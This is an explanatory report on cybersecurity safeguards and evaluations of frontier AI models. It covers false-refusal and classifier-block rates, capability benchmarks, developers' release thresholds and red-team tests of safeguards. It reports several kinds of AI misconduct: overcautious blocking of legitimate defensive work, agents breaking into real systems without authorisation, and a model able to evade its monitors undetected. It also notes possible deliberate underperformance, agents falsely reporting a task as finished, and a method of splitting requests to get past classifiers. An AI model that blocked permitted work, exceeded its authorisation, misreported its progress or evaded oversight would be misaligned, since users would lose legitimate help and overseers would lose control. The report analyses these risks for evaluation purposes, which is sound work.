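The example applies only to requests as sensitive as those in the test, and most programming requests are far less sensitive. In a broader test of sensitive but acceptable prompts, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and 1.54 percent in the Claude.ai app. Opus 5 refused 0.09 and 0.47 percent, respectively. An average across so many subjects can be low even when the refusal rate for security work is much higher.

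### Blocks by safety classifiers

The paired test scores the model alone, so users of the finished product may see additional refusals from the safety classifiers. Anthropic chose a broader safety margin for Claude Fable 5, which should make these refusals more common than on Opus 5, and one published test supports this.

The test was FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. It puts particular emphasis on science and engineering, including computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Anthropic reports the following blocks:

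| Model | Calls to the model flagged | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |

The two columns differ because an agent calls the model many times during one attempt. FrontierBench doesn't test security, so the 42 percent is not a false refusal rate for security work. Anthropic also doesn't say which classifiers raised the flags, and those for biological risks could have flagged some of the biology tasks. Still, a benchmark of scientific and engineering problems should contain few real attacks, so most of the flags were probably mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a safety classifier on the same test.

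When one of the agent's calls was flagged, Anthropic's system passed it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that scored 18.7 percent on the benchmark when used alone. Fable 5 scored 33.7 percent with this arrangement and might have done better without it. A survey that counted only refusals would not measure this drop in quality, because the user still receives an answer.

Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It reports that the Opus 5 safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than the Fable 5 safeguards did. Real conversations are a better basis than invented prompts, but this sample leaves out defenders who had already stopped using Claude. The labelling model may also misjudge the same ambiguous requests as the safeguard classifier, which would leave some false blocks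 out of the results.

### What happened to blocked defenders

Individual accounts show what users experience when a model blocks their work. In April 2026 Helton, who does red team work, asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, for instance when a programmer saves a change. Claude Code responded with an error about "violative cyber content", invited him to apply for verified access, and suggested an older model if the refusals continued.

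He reports that after Anthropic approved him for dual-use work, Claude Code also wrote ransomware for him, although Anthropic had told him the approval excluded it. This is a single account, but it includes both kinds of mistake, since the safeguards had earlier blocked a question about configuration options.

*The safety penalty*, from the technology company Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes the same problem for whole organisations. Most security teams can't afford to build and run a leading model, so they rely on a few providers whose safeguards are designed for the general public. One of its examples is a model that refuses to deobfuscate malware, which means making deliberately obscured code readable. Talos advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse. If they published those records, outsiders would have a measure of false refusals in daily work, which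 neither the competition data nor Anthropic's 61 prompts can provide.

Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as defenders hand work to agents. A student who is refused can reword the question or do the task by hand, but an agent responding to a break-in at night might skip the step, leave the system exposed and report that it had finished. They did not test this, and a well-designed agent could alert a person instead, but the risk is a good reason to measure completed work as well as refusals.

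### When is caution worth the cost?

The number of false refusals doesn't show whether a model is too strict, because wrongly refusing a legitimate request and fulfilling a malicious one do unequal harm. Suppose each false refusal wastes ten minutes of a legitimate user's time. If a model wrongly refuses 15 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, those users lose two and a half hours in total, which is a small loss if stopping the malicious request keeps spyware off someone's phone.

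But refusing a request does not always prevent an attack. If nine in ten of the people refused would have found a keylogger elsewhere, or would never have used it, the time lost per prevented case rises to 25 hours. That may still be justified to protect a victim of stalking.

Ten minutes is also a poor estimate for some users. A programmer whose question is refused can usually go to another tool, but a company under attack may lose data in the meantime. A woman who suspects her partner has put a keylogger on her laptop may not know where else to ask.

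The case for caution is strongest when one success could do great damage. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the espionage campaign that used Claude Code as an example of the real harm that follows when refusal policies fail. It also warns that overly restrictive policies can make a model much less valuable to defenders. Its proposal is to assess each request on five properties:

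- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users are likely to make such a request
- how technically complex the request is, which affects both the harm and the benefit

A refusal rate leaves out how many requesters have a good reason to ask and how much the answers would help an attacker. Most requests to find or remove a keylogger come from people with a good reason to ask, and the answers give an attacker little help, so even a low false refusal rate on them is hard to justify. Few people have a good reason to ask for a hidden keylogger that sends its records elsewhere, so a developer can accept a much higher false refusal rate on those requests.

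## How cyber capability is tested and tied to release decisions

Refusal tests measure which requests a model refuses. Before releasing a strong model, a developer also needs to know what the model could do if it never refused, and whether a determined person could get past its safeguards. A model can do well in one of these areas and badly in another, so developers test them separately.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic tested what the model can do by running it as Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In 245 of 250 attempts, the model wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for part of an old version of Firefox. Anthropic also sent it harmful requests without the classifiers to see what it would agree to do, and hired outside companies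 to attack Fable 5.1, the public version, to see whether the safeguards held.

Anthropic gives no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1. Classifiers consistently flagged requests during the cyber capability tests, and Fable 5.1 usually passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, so its scores would have been almost the same as Opus 4.8's.

### Why testers switch off the safeguards

A capability score counts a refusal as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about creating biological threats. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. The model's real ability lies somewhere between those scores. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80 percent, so whether the model reaches it depends on how OpenAI counts those answers.

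Safeguards can fail, and developers lift some of them for verified users. Anthropic considers test results without safeguards the most relevant to its risk assessment, partly because they reflect the capabilities available to people who have access to Mythos 5.1 for security work.

Testing this way has its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

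The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. In tests of seven models on two simulated networks, totalling 122 runs, agents took actions that nobody had authorised. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had disabled some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, but had not explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do online. AISI ended the tests and quarantined the affected systems.

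### Why a basic keylogger is too easy a test

A capability test separates strong models from weak ones only if some of them fail it. A basic keylogger does little more than read input and write it to a file, and in 2025 even the small models in *MalGEN* produced programs that captured input. Any leading model of late 2026 could presumably write one. Passing the test would show that a model could help someone spy on a partner, but not whether it could break into a hospital's network.

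Much harder tests have become too easy as well. OpenAI used an internal set of hacking challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench to judge whether models reached its High level of cyber capability, but retired both because its models now score close to the maximum. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which tested whether a model could reproduce known flaws, for the same reason.

### The main kinds of test

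| Kind of test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A question, sometimes with a choice of answers | The right answer | Whether the model can act on it |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | A small target system with a weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag" | Linking many steps across several machines |
| Exploiting known flaws | A flawed program, often with a crash or patch to start from | Taking control of the program | Finding the flaw |
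| Finding new flaws | Current software and a goal | A demonstrated flaw or a working attack | Reaching a real victim and staying unnoticed |
| Simulated networks | Access to a network and a goal | Reaching the goal, or the number of steps completed | Usually, defenders who respond |

Knowledge questions are the simplest kind of test, and cybersecurity testing now mostly uses other kinds. OpenAI still uses them for biology, where a model can't do the laboratory work itself, but none of its automated cyber tests for Astra consists of them. In cybersecurity, testers can let the model attempt the attack in a closed environment. The difference between knowing techniques and applying them matters for keyloggers too, since DeepSeek R1 identified many of the right techniques but wrote a program that experts had to repair.

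Capture-the-flag tasks test whether a model can apply security knowledge. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as web exploitation and working out what a compiled program does. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

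AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

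The newest estimates are the least certain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, AISI has timed few people on them, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but the resulting estimates understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

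### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Tests of exploitation start with a known flaw. ExploitBench gives the model the patch for a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a version of V8 that still has the flaw. It covers 41 flaws, with 16 milestones for each, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic's Firefox test provides crashes that an earlier Claude model found, and the model being tested must turn one into an exploit that can read and copy a secret.

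OSS-Fuzz, another of Anthropic's tests, covers both finding flaws and exploiting them. It has about 830 starting points in open-source software, and the model gets no clues about where the flaws are. The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | Firefox: full exploits in 250 runs | OSS-Fuzz: caused at least a crash | OSS-Fuzz: reached the top score |
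|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 22 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 131 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 | 221 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 222 | 245 | 78.7% | 17 |

The last three models are about equally good at finding flaws but differ widely in how well they exploit them. A developer that tested only discovery would have missed most of the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even Mythos 5.1 reached the top score on only about 2 percent of the OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 98 percent in the Firefox test, where it was given a crash to start from. The Firefox test also leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so the 98 percent does not measure the chance of taking over a real user's computer.

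Old flaws in a model's training data may also inflate its test scores. OpenAI thinks this may have happened with Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws.

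Astra's score isn't comparable to the Claude results in the table because OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, while the table counts every successful run.

FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, comes closer to real attacks because it uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the benchmark's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14 to 63 percent. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

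### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model attempts a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or break in.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, an early version of Opus 5 finished in 8 of 10, according to AISI findings that Anthropic published in the model's system card.

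Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. For three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes failed attempts. AISI judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos Preview on this range, despite the higher count.

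It is much clearer that leading models can now attack this kind of network on their own. But the network is an easy target, because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute's conclusion covers only small companies with weak security, and only once an attacker is already inside their network.

Two other ranges are harder. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, but Opus 5 never did. "Doing Life" resembles "The Last Ones" but adds some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished it by July, though Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. Detection systems in these ranges record what the model does, but nobody acts on the alerts, whereas a real company might disconnect the affected machines early in the attack.

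Irregular's CyScenarioBench adds monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees, some more careful about security than others. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges and reported average success rates of 47.0 percent for Mythos 5, 33.7 percent for Opus 5 and 24.4 percent for Opus 4.8. Astra averaged 59 percent in Irregular's own run of ten challenges. These simulations still can't reproduce a security team that knows its network and can call for help.

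### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
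- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

A hardened system is one configured to resist attack. Keyloggers fall far below both levels, since a person can write one without relying on an unknown flaw and install it on an unlocked laptop without defeating any defences.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High, which it did as a precaution. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

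The most important evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it any ideas. Astra received the source code of a widely used browser and instructions to find and exploit unknown flaws. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

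Irregular, by contrast, saw Astra break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI has withheld the names and configurations of the products its experts used, to protect systems that may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't check how hardened they were. The published evidence that Astra can defeat a hardened system is fairly strong, but the evidence that it can defeat "many" is weaker. OpenAI was still right to choose the higher level, because underrating a model could leave critical systems exposed, which is worse than the delay and blocked users that come from overrating it.

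### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their levels

Anthropic uses two tiers for cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations entirely by itself, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says the model is getting closer to Tier 2.

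Anthropic therefore put its strongest model in its lower tier on the same day that OpenAI put Astra at its highest level. These labels don't show that Astra is far more dangerous, because the two companies define their levels differently. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by writing exploits alone, while Anthropic's Tier 2 describes a complete operation.

The tiers are evidently not the only factor in Anthropic's release decisions, since it also restricts models that haven't reached Tier 2. In April 2026 it released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers. It later explained, in its announcement of Fable 5, that models of this class had reached "a threshold where they present significant risks".

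Some people thought the restriction was excessive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On AISI's expert tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch. But Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range twice as often as GPT-5.5 in May, so similar scores on short tasks don't settle whether the models are equally capable. The range comparison is weak evidence too, because each model had only ten attempts.

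Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level if it would help attackers enough to add to harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert threshold as an early warning, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that threshold but not the critical level.

### How test results changed the safeguards

Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet the model wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. In response, Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Fable 5. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

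The one difference from Fable 5 is that anyone may use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that programmers need to check source code to write secure software, while attackers without the source code are more likely to need to search compiled programs.

Anthropic extended the same permission to Fable 5.1 but otherwise made its safeguards stricter than those on Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capability, while it works on making the classifiers more accurate. Fable 5.1 therefore blocks more harmless defensive work than Opus 5. It still blocks much less than Fable 5 did at launch, despite being more capable, so better classifiers and clearer rules can prevent some of the unnecessary blocking. Anthropic advises people to use Opus 5 with verified access for security work that Fable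 5.1 blocks.

The Critical finding affected OpenAI's own staff as well as its customers. OpenAI encrypted stored versions of Astra, monitored all internal use in which the model had access to tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests when an account looks risky. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

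### Do the safeguards hold?

Anthropic tests its safeguards by attacking them with a language model that never refuses. The attacking model can send up to 400 messages to the protected model, sees when a message is blocked, and can go back and try another approach. Each task has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting the attacker's server. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant to these attacks as Fable 5.

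Outside testers at Trajectory Labs found a weakness that is more relevant to keyloggers. In about 74 hours of testing, they never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten cases they split a task into harmless-looking requests that did not reveal the target or the purpose. Four of these led to a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the dangerous parts. Anthropic plays this down because the method took a lot of manual work and weaker models could probably do as well without Fable 5.1's help.

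That reassurance is reasonable for the exploits in the test. A keylogger would be far easier to split into parts, because each of its basic functions is ordinary programming. Putting the parts together would take some skill, but much less than an exploit requires. No classifier that looks at one conversation can reliably prevent this if the person asks for each part separately.

### What the tests miss

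Developers run most of these tests on their own models and decide what to publish. They could overstate a model's abilities to impress customers or understate them to avoid a delay. Some methods also leave room for error. When Anthropic used ExploitGym, for example, the same model that wrote an exploit also judged whether it had used the intended flaw. Outside testers such as AISI and Irregular provide a valuable check, but for unreleased models they rely on the developer for access and may receive an early version.

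A test can also underestimate a model. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better tools or more time could produce stronger results. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would make its score too low. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being detected, though OpenAI did not find it doing so in ordinary use.

Thresholds also bind only the companies that adopt them. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tests, and it has since measured a smaller gap. The newer result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

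The tests provide little information about stalking. Companies designed the thresholds for severe harm to well-defended systems, and a man who uses his wife's passcode to spy on her isn't attacking such a system. The closest measure in Anthropic's September card, reported outside the cybersecurity chapter, is a test of conversations about tracking and surveillance. A Claude model plays a user whose aims emerge gradually, and graders check whether the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Without the instructions that the Claude.ai app adds, Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than Mythos 5, although it was better at writing exploits.

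This conversation test measures the risk more directly than any exploit benchmark, but it covers only the model's replies. A better test would give volunteers with no programming experience a spare phone they can unlock and either an ordinary assistant or only a search engine, then compare how many in each group get hidden monitoring to work. Researchers could also have volunteers play victims and count how many find the monitoring with the assistant's help.
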